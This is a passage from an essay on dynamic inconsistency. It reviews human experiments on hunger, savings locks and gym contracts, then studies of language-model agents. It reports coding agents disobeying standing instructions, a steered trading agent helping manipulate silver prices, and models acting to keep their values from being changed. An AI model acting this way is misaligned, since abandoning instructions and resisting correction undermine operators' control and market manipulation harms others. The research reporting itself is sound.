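Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, studied women's decisions during childbirth, including whether to have an anaesthetic. A woman who planned to do without one may ask for it in labour because she has learned that the pain is worse than she expected, which would not be dynamic inconsistency. But labour may also have changed how much the pain matters to her compared with everything else. Her view some weeks later helps to separate these explanations.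 If she again wishes she had done without the anaesthetic, even though she now knows how bad the pain is, then learning about the pain can't fully explain why she asked for it.

Psychologists call people "hot" when they are in a state such as pain, hunger or fear, and "cold" when they are not. George Loewenstein argued that people in one state struggle to imagine what they will want in the other, which he called an intrapersonal empathy gap. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, describe one of his experiments, in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already seen the questions and become curious.

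Read and van Leeuwen tested how hunger affects snack choices among 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack in a week's time, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers told each person which of these times the snack would arrive. A week later they came back and let everyone choose again from the full range. The table shows how many of the 50 people in each group took an unhealthy snack. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the reported rates of switching.

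| State when choosing in advance | State when eating | Unhealthy, chosen in advance | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People who expected to be hungry when the snack arrived chose unhealthy snacks more often, by 30 points or more. Like the woman who packs an umbrella for the rain, they were allowing for their later situation. But people who were hungry while choosing also picked unhealthy snacks more often, by about 20 points, although that hunger would be long gone when they ate. Those who chose crisps for a time when they would be full had probably misjudged what they would want then, since few people would want to force crisps on a later self who isn't hungry.

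All four groups moved towards unhealthy snacks on the day, including the two whose hunger was the same both times. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched, compared with about five of the other 101. Careless answers would have produced more switching in both directions.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, and illustrate it with invented scores. Fruit is worth 25 points when eaten and 200 later, while the unhealthy snack is worth 100 at each time. If everything after the present counts half, fruit scores 125 and the unhealthy snack 150 when both are available now. A week ahead, all the points are in the future and count half, so fruit scores 112.5 and the unhealthy snack 100. The two snacks arrive together in both cases, so a person can change her mind even when she isn't choosing between an earlier and a later reward.

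It is less clear whether people foresaw the switch. Read and van Leeuwen think they could have, because someone who was hungry both times only had to notice what she wanted the first time. They compare her to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette, demanding self-control only of her later self. However, she might know how hungry she will be and still misjudge how she will react to a chocolate bar within reach. The researchers had asked people to choose the snack they "would want", which mixes a forecast with a decision.

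The experiment also discouraged people from sticking to their plans. Many felt they should take the snack they had originally chosen, until the researchers reminded them that they could have any snack. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that plans still had some influence, because the groups that had planned to eat more fruit also ate more of it. Among people who were hungry on the day, though, the difference was only about two people out of 50 (six compared with four).

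### Who chooses to be bound

A locked savings account is a real-world example of precommitment. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes one that the researchers designed with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a target balance and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned no extra interest for accepting the lock.

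The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had assigned at random to three groups. About half were to be offered the account, a quarter received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the rest received no visit. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) accepted.

After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the group that had no visit, an increase equal to 81 per cent of what clients had held before. The average includes clients who declined, so if the offer affected only those who accepted, their extra savings averaged roughly three or four times that amount. Ashraf and colleagues counted all of a client's accounts at the bank, so transfers between those accounts can't explain the rise, but money brought in from elsewhere might explain part of it.

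Before making the offer, the researchers asked whether people would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 in six months or 300 in seven. They adjusted the sums to find how much each person needed to be paid to wait. About 27 per cent were more patient about the distant choice, the pattern hyperbolic discounting predicts, and about 20 per cent were less patient. Women with the hyperbolic pattern were more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

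The opposite reversal didn't predict who would open an account, which suggests that it was mostly noise. But answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream didn't predict this either, even though the researchers had included ice cream as an ideal example of temptation. The evidence linking these reversals to demand for commitment is therefore weaker than the result for money suggests.

Some of the 72 per cent who declined may have had no trouble saving, and others may have wanted to keep their money available, so declining does not show that someone was naive. Accepting does not prove that someone was guarding against a later self either, since some women may have been protecting their savings from their families. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that the offer later increased women's power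 over household decisions by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations on an index. It links this increase to the women's sole control of the locked money.

Questions about money may also be a poor way to detect dynamic inconsistency, because someone who receives money today can spend it next month. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared choices about when to receive money with choices about when to do effortful tasks. They found very little inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. People who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment. At least some inconsistent people therefore seem to know that they are inconsistent, as sophisticated choice requires.

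Experiments on effort may still understate present bias. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when their choice was certain to take effect. Economists often have people make many choices and then carry out only one, picked at random. Each choice is therefore unlikely to take effect, which may weaken the temptation they want to measure.

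### Telling the types apart

Demand for commitment can reveal sophisticated people, but it can't distinguish naive people from resolute ones, because neither group sees a need to restrict its later choices. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to identify all three types among 50 students at the University of York. The students' inconsistency came from attitudes to risk instead of shifting weights, but their choices had the same structure as the assistant's.

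Suppose a student prefers £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £50. She also prefers a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30, although these are the same two options with the chances of winning divided by four. At her first decision, she can either take a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of £31 and a 75 per cent chance of £1, or continue. If she continues, she has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second decision, where she chooses between £30 for certain and the 80 per cent chance of £50.

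At the start, the student's first choice is to continue and then go for the £50. Her second is the £31 gamble, and her last is to continue and then take the £30. But if she reaches the second decision, she will prefer the £30.

| Type | What the student does | What this is worth from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, then takes the £30 | 25% chance of £30 |
| Resolute | Continues, then goes for the £50 | 20% chance of £50 |
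| Sophisticated | Takes the first gamble | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 |

The naive student's result is dominated, since the first gamble would have paid £1 more whether or not she was lucky. Hey and Lotito rigged the chance events to observe people's later choices, and they admitted that this was a deception.

These choices reveal a person's type only if the person has conflicting preferences and makes few errors. Hey and Lotito note that people in such experiments change their answers roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. The researchers therefore used three versions of the problem with different prizes, and also had people bid for the right to play. For each person, they fitted a model of each type to the 24 bids and decisions and chose the type that fitted best.

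By this method, 25 of the students were naive, 20 resolute and five sophisticated. The distinction has no meaning for someone whose attitudes to risk are consistent, and only 28 students clearly showed attitudes that can cause a conflict. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated.

The bids help to identify sophisticated people, who should offer less for a plan they don't expect to carry out. But naive and resolute people, the two largest groups, should bid the same amount because both expect to follow the plan. Therefore only the decisions made after some of the risk had passed, six of the 24 observations, can distinguish these two groups.

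Some of the classifications are also very close. Hey and Lotito present one student as a clear example of a naive subject, but applying their formula to the scores they report gives that student a probability of about 34 per cent of being naive and 33 per cent of being each of the other types.

It is also unclear whether the resolute students were resisting temptation. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many of them, and think people used the 15 minutes they had to practise each set of problems to settle on a strategy. A student who then carried out that strategy without reconsidering may never have wanted to take the £30, and would resemble an assistant executing a stored policy. A gamble on a screen is also less tempting than a chocolate bar is to a hungry person.

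Other experiments found different results. Georgalos (2016) had people choose investments without knowing the exact probabilities. Most of those whose choices were affected by this uncertainty were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) added a fourth type, myopic. The share of each type seems to depend heavily on the task and on which types the researcher allows for, so none of these figures is a good estimate for people in general.

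### Paying for visits that never happen

Gym contracts show what can happen when a firm sells to people who wrongly forecast their own behavior. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. Members could pay by the month, with automatic renewal, or buy a year's membership for the price of ten months. Two of the clubs also sold a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit.

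Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 per visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same visits without a contract. On average, monthly members could have saved about $600 of the $1,400 they paid over their membership.

These members expected to go 9.5 times a month on average but went 4.2 times. At the average full-price fee of about $79, 9.5 visits would cost about $8.30 each, less than with the pass. Choosing the monthly contract was therefore reasonable given their forecast, as in other cases of naive choice, and doesn't necessarily show that they were bad at arithmetic.

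A sophisticated member might also pay too much per visit, because a flat fee makes each visit free once she has paid it, which gives her later self one less excuse to stay at home. But she wouldn't expect to go twice as often as she does. She also probably wouldn't wait as long to cancel as actual members do. They let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which wastes about $180 at $79 a month.

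Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay for more than a year. Annual contracts ended unless the member renewed, while monthly contracts continued unless the member cancelled. A member who keeps putting off cancelling or renewing until next week will keep paying for a monthly contract but let an annual one lapse.

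DellaVigna and Malmendier considered several other explanations. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the results, but neither could explain the mistaken forecasts. The possibility that members overestimated their future efficiency is harder to rule out. Someone who wrongly expects to have more free time next month will also overestimate her visits, even if the weight she gives exercise never changes. The gym data are therefore good evidence of false forecasts, but weaker evidence that the members' weights shifted.

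The clubs also don't fit the definition of a money pump, because they don't trade anything back and forth. The loss is closer to the assistant's B-minus, since the member could have had the same visits for less money. This assumes that paying $10 each time wouldn't have put her off going. Competition had made the cheaper option widely available: 82 of the 97 clubs surveyed in the Boston area let people pay by the visit. But a member who overestimates how often she will go has no reason to choose it.

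A later trial found a similar error. According to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, 836 new gym members expected to go three times a week on average. They went about twice in the first week and about once a week after eight weeks. Some had been promised gift cards worth $30 or $60 if they went nine times in six weeks, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because the rewards were too small.

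### What an AI system need not share

Nobody in these studies could permanently stop their value weights from shifting. An office worker can't decide after lunch that hunger will never again affect what she wants at five o'clock. An AI system has no body that makes its value weights shift, and its developers may be able to change whatever does make them shift.

Forecasting could also be easier for a machine. People have to imagine a hot state while they are cold, and the Amsterdam results suggest that they do this only partly. A developer could instead give a copy of the assistant a deadline and see whether it abandons the long report. If it does, the calm assistant could choose S without ever having turned in a B-minus. The test would help only if the copy faced the same pressures that the assistant would face later.

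Gym members could learn from months of their own attendance, though many still kept paying. But an AI assistant that starts each task with no record of previous ones could make the same mistake every time, however well it reasons.

People give extra weight to what is immediate, and this seems to drive much of their inconsistency over snacks and work. The assistant could be perfectly patient about future rewards and still abandon the long report, so showing that an AI system discounts at a constant rate would not show that its plans are stable. A closer human parallel is the effect of present hunger on which snacks people choose for the following week, because hunger changes their choice even when the delay is the same.

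The Philippine clients needed a bank to bind them. A program can instead include a rule that it cannot later change, although its operator may still be able to remove the rule. Many of the Amsterdam workers felt some obligation to take the snack they had first chosen, but an AI system would tend to keep to its earlier choice only if its design or training had produced that tendency.

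## What tests of language models show

Researchers can run the same language model many times from the same starting point, changing one sentence of what it reads or even part of its internal state, which nobody could do with the Amsterdam office workers. This makes it easy to change a model's choices. But a changed choice doesn't necessarily mean that the model's value weights have changed, and even if they have, its earlier and later selves may not be in conflict.

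### Do the weights shift?

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents running on three models released in the second half of 2025 (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1). They gave each agent a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one version, the agent had to export raw user records to keep the data useful, and in the opposite version it had to anonymise them. Two other pairs of versions set convenience against security and efficiency against security. Each run had 12 tasks in random order, and each model did ten runs of each version. In half of the versions, the code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators.

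GPT-5 mini exported raw records as instructed when there were no comments, but almost always disobeyed when the comments supported privacy. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, its violation rate reached 100 per cent by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and towards security over convenience, but it followed the instruction that favoured efficiency. Comments against privacy or security had little effect on either model. Grok Code Fast 1 was mostly consistent, but it stopped protecting privacy when the comments favoured more useful data.

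This asymmetry suggests that two of the three models give privacy and security more weight than convenience. It doesn't show that any weight changed between the first task and the ninth, because by the ninth the agent had read many more comments, some of which contained new information. A notice that auditors have found a serious breach, for example, gives the agent reason to expect a worse result from exporting raw records. The same notice also gave orders, so an agent that followed it may have just been obeying the latest instruction.

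In the weighted-sum model, an observer can't tell from a single choice whether the assistant has learned something new or its weights have changed. The assistant abandons the long report (A) for the late quick one (B-minus) because its weights shift. A scores 7 points higher than B-minus on thoroughness and 6 points lower on speed. With its calm weights, the assistant would also switch if it learned that finishing A would lose more than 16.3 points of speed instead of 6.

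A second group of experiments tested whether an agent picks up drift from what has already happened in a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while messages urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift by how much of the budget went into the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted, while five models from 2025 barely did: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

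The researchers then let each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, although they were still instructed to maximise profit. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to that goal. The further drift is consistent with shard theory, since a long record of green investments could activate an influence on the models' choices, but the models might also have been continuing a pattern.

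Some of the drift came from an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini returned fully to pursuing profit only when told explicitly that the budget included shares it already held. Without that clarification, agents often wrote messages in line with the right goal but still scored as drifting.

Obedience to the most recent message doesn't explain the results well either. In a separate test, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message immediately asked for low emissions. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B followed it next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B didn't resist inherited drift even fairly well, as it should have if obedience explained drift. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched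 to the new one.

Changing a model's internal state while keeping its text input the same gives the model no new information or instructions. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from March 2025. The manuscript is unreviewed and was still in progress when last updated in November 2026. In the test, the model plays a silver trader at Deutsche Bank, and an agent from another bank asks it to help manipulate the price of silver.

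Margolin first varied how the other bank worded its requests. Each wording had ten runs with six scored requests in each.

| Wording of the request | Share of requests the agent went along with |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% |
| Possible gain | 10% |
| Gain that depends on the agent | 18% |
| Possible loss | 25% |
| Loss the agent would be to blame for | 33% |

Margolin then extracted the internal states produced by texts evoking these frames and added them to the model's activations as it traded. With the loss and blame states, the agent refused all 60 requests, although loss and blame wording had made it more willing to comply. With the gain and credit states, it complied with 32 per cent of requests, compared with 13 per cent when Margolin added nothing, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At one saved decision, the agent sold silver as requested in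 37 of 40 replies with an added state, one of ten without one, and none of ten with a random state of the same strength.

The random state makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have had this effect. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing a change in weights while the facts stay the same. Yet Margolin also reports that framing makes the model worse at recognising manipulation, so an added state might change what the agent believes about the request instead of how much weight it gives to honest trading. A researcher also imposed these states, and the agent might never enter them in ordinary use.

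*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion prompts with added emotional states in a small Qwen3 model from 2025. A prompt describing fear made the model refuse nearly every gamble, however good the odds. An added fear state had a milder effect that depended on the odds. In the paper's illustration of the prompted case, the model works out that gambling pays better but declines because "the user wants me to show fear". A model that reasons this way is playing a role, and its own value weights may not have changed.

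### Telling a shift from noise

An agent with constant weights can still choose differently from one occasion to the next if it carries out its preferences badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) presents a method for estimating preferences and such faults together. Its utility function covers the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The method also allows for five faults: discounting later consequences, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the last action, and lapsing into choosing without regard to value.

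For the first fault, the method values an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta U + \delta\, V(s')\right],$$

where $\Delta U$ is the immediate change in utility, $V(s')$ is the value of choosing well from the next state onward, and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ the agent ranks actions by the final result, and at $\delta = 0$ it considers only the next step. A separate number gives the chance that it looks only one step ahead on any particular decision. An agent that does this now and then could seem to have fluctuating weights.

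Abels and colleagues tested the method on language models playing 24 roles in three games about shared resources and collective risk. Allowing for faults improved predictions of held-out choices, and a fit from one game helped predict play in the others. Preferences measured with established questionnaires didn't consistently predict play, a reason for caution about any study based on isolated questions.

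The method assumes that preferences stay constant throughout a game, so a real shift would probably show up as imprecision or lapses. To look for shifts, researchers would have to let the weights depend on the situation and see whether this improves the predictions.

Noise also means that one broken plan proves little. Suppose the assistant chooses between A and B-minus by a standard logistic rule, so that

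$$P(\text{B-minus}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,U(\text{A})-U(\text{B-minus})}}.$$

With its calm weights, the model would turn in B-minus by mistake about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent with its hurried weights. The gap between those rates is the evidence for a shift. With ten runs in each condition, the standard error of each estimated rate can be as high as 16 percentage points, and with 100 runs it is at most 5.

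A model's choice can also change during deliberation. According to *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents changed their preferred action six times on average before settling on one. Even a preference with a confidence above 0.9 had a 9 per cent chance of later changing. A researcher who treated the first preference in the reasoning as the agent's plan would therefore mistake many changes during deliberation for reversals of that plan.

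The way options are presented can also affect a model's choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among investments that differed in expected return and risk. Moving an option to another place in the list, or adding one that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so these changes affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent.

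### Does a later choice conflict with an earlier one?

In an early test, reported in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000, then divided $1,000 by that sum to get the weight the model gave to money at that delay. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a hyperbolic curve fitted these weights closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, though the researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

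Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent drop its plans. Mazeika and colleagues only asked what the model preferred at a single date, so they didn't observe it dropping a plan.

A questionnaire that asks only about present preferences cannot show whether a model will later reverse its choice. Suppose a model gives money $n$ months away a weight of $1/(1+0.1n)$ and can have $1,000 in month 12 or $1,070 in month 13. At first the two sums are worth about 455 and 465, so it plans to wait. If the model always measures delays from the current month, then in month 12 the sums are worth 1,000 and about 973, and it takes the $1,000 instead. If it keeps the weight it originally gave to each date, like Miller and Yampolskiy's frozen discounter, it still waits. Both kinds of model would give the same answers to the questionnaire on the first day. Millner and Heal raised the same objection to an experiment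 whose subjects never revisited a choice.

A language model with no memory of earlier conversations might well measure delays from the start of each new one. The discount curve is therefore a reason to expect preference reversals, but finding one would require asking the model to choose again at a later date.

Later work also gives reasons to doubt the curve. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models similar questions about taking money now or later, but calculates an interest rate only if a model's answers are consistent enough. It separately checks whether the model can apply a given interest rate, since if it can't, its answers may reflect poor arithmetic rather than impatience. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models had only a limited sense that money loses value with delay. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports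 that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether hyperbolic discount curves fit language models. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from July 2025. On a standard 27-question test, they found discount rates below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates in a hyperbolic formula, as is usual for this test, a reward 100 days away keeps about 43 per cent of its value for people and at least 67 per cent for the models. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

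The researchers traced the preference to particular layers of the network and could change it there. Adding a suitable pattern of activation multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. As in Margolin's experiment, a model's choices changed although its text didn't. This doesn't show that anything in ordinary use would cause the same change.

They also tested whether models take account of deadlines. Each of 960 questions offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When a question set a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on which option came first. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.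 Models that can't use a deadline in a simple question are poorly suited to research on how deadlines affect their values.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, come closer to testing conflict over time, because the same agent faces the same choice repeatedly. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take one point and stop, or wait, and if it waits to the end it gets two points. The September 2026 study covers 84,540 runs by eight models dating from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to August 2025. The researchers varied the character the agent played (such as a child who craves the reward), whether it could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

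Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6 per cent of agents claimed the point early, although the 14,025 early claims they analysed would be only 16.6 per cent of agents. About 6 per cent claimed at the first step and so never changed course. The interesting cases are the agents that waited at least once and then claimed early.

Discounting can't explain those cases. Let $\lambda(d)$ be the weight of a reward $d$ steps away, which falls as $d$ grows. At step $t$, the agent compares $2\lambda(20-t)$ for waiting with $\lambda(0)$ for claiming. The value of waiting rises at every step, while the value of claiming stays the same because the small reward is always available immediately. An agent that preferred to wait at the start therefore has even more reason to wait later, whether its discounting is hyperbolic or exponential.

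Agents that gave in late had therefore either changed how much they valued the larger reward or made something like a slip. A very low rate of slips would be enough to explain the late claims. If an agent that has waited once has a 0.7 per cent chance of claiming at each remaining step, about 12 per cent of such agents will claim before the end, which matches the overall figures.

The agents' stated reasons changed over time. In the first six steps, 43 per cent of the agents who claimed wrote of desire or impulse. In the last six, only 16 per cent did, and 20 per cent wrote of tiredness or boredom. This change may reflect a shift in weights, or the models may have written whatever suited the assigned character and the moment. Reasons depended heavily on character, with 54 per cent of the children's about impulse and 64 per cent of the seniors' about costs and benefits. The researchers didn't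 ask any agent for its plan at the start, so we can't say how many departed from their plans.

### Can someone profit from a model's inconsistency?

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured a different kind of sure loss from the assistant's. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, because the other side's probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the next return was to fall in various ranges.

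In one example, a model gave one range a probability of 0.4000 and the neighbouring range 0.3833, but gave the two ranges together 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Someone could buy a third of a unit of the bet on each range and sell a third of a unit of the bet on both together. The payouts always cancel, leaving a profit of about 0.011. On average, the best bets guaranteed a profit of 0.002 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, two models from mid-2025. Irrelevant details in a question could make a model's answers ten times as exploitable.

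The study tests whether forecasts are consistent using bets placed all at once, so it doesn't test whether values shift between situations. An agent with perfectly consistent forecasts could still exchange report A for report B near a deadline and then pay to exchange it back. However, the effect of irrelevant details makes shifting value weights harder to study. If a deadline or an emotional message also disturbs a model's forecasts, its choices may change even though its value weights haven't.

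Buchanan and Foster tested models for the kind of cyclic preferences in Gustafsson's story of the professor, and found almost no cycles in how the models ranked investments. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models. The dean's trick depends on such cycles, so it would have few chances to work on these models, but the pump with two reports doesn't need them. None of these studies moved a model back and forth between situations and charged it for each exchange.

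### Does a model foresee or bind its later choices?

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a test of self-prediction. A model reads an ethical dilemma and estimates the probabilities that its "future self" will give to each action after reasoning step by step. The model then does the reasoning. This tests whether a model can foresee the effect of thinking longer, but the assistant needs to foresee the effect of a deadline.

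*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a more suitable question, describing two situations to a model and asking in which one it would be more likely to take a certain action. The paper's conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. A generic forecast would help the assistant only if the assistant reacted to deadlines as most models do. The forecast would not show that the assistant was unusually prone to abandoning long reports.

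There is less evidence about binding. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with ones in which the model's own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers say the answers don't show that models resist such changes. In other tests, some models have acted to keep their values from being changed. But to count as sophisticated, an agent would have to guard against its own predictable shifts, not just resist changes that somebody else wants to make.

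Designers can also bind an agent to its plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that plays simple interactive games while a separate program stores its commitments. The agent never abandoned its plan when this program was on, but did so at essentially every opportunity when it was off. The comparison covers one game and three runs of each version, and one of the runs without the program gave no usable measure. The agent also didn't choose to use the program, so the result is not evidence of whether it would have wanted to.

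Models may also have a tendency that resembles resolve. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports that a model's earlier answers steer its later ones. For example, whether a model says chess is a sport can affect whether it later says chess is mainly a hobby. The effect depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, shared across topics, and the researchers could remove the effect with little loss of general ability in most of the models. An agent that finishes a report because it earlier wrote "I will finish" may therefore only be staying consistent with its own text.

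### The experiment still needed

None of these studies combines eliciting a plan, offering a way to commit in advance, changing the situation and recording the later choice, and no preprint since 2025 appears to do so either. The assistant's task shows how such an experiment could work.

To look for a shift in value weights, the researchers would first start many copies of a model on the long report. Some copies would choose between A and B-minus while the deadline was far off, and others when it was close. Every copy would know about the deadline from the start, so its approach would add no new information, and no message would tell a copy which value to favour. If both groups chose B-minus equally often, there would be no deadline effect to study.

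If the groups differed, the researchers would describe the coming deadline to additional calm copies and ask each one separately what it wants chosen near the deadline and what it expects to choose. The first question is the endorsement test. Read and van Leeuwen's snack question did not separate the two.

The calm copies would then get the chance to lock in A. With no other report available, an assistant that foresaw B-minus would give up as much as 3.1 points for the lock, so the researchers should vary the number of points it requires. They should also offer, in exchange for points, a guarantee that the choice will stay open. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who foresee temptation will give something up to commit themselves, while those who discount the future because it is uncertain will do so to keep their options open. Making both offers would help show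 whether a model that favours early rewards is impatient or doubts that later ones will arrive.

Near the deadline, some copies would be shown their earlier plan and others would not. Both groups would decide without a lock, regardless of what they had offered to pay for one. All four kinds of agent prefer A when calm. The table shows what each would do, ignoring noise.

| Kind of agent | Expects to choose | Pays for the lock? | Chooses with the plan in view | Chooses without it |
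|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights don't shift | A | No | A | A |
| Naive | A | No | B-minus | B-minus |
| Sophisticated | B-minus | Yes | B-minus | B-minus |
| Resolute | A | No | A | B-minus |

Hiding an agent's plan from it distinguishes a resolute agent from one whose weights never shifted. Hey and Lotito couldn't do this with students, who remembered their own plans. But hiding the plan wouldn't show whether an agent is resolute or just tends to agree with what it said earlier. To test that, the researchers could give some copies a trivial earlier statement in favour of finishing that was never a plan, and see whether it had the same effect as a plan.

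The same set-up could test the money pump. After a copy had traded A for B under pressure, the researchers would let the deadline pass and offer to return A in exchange for B plus a fee.
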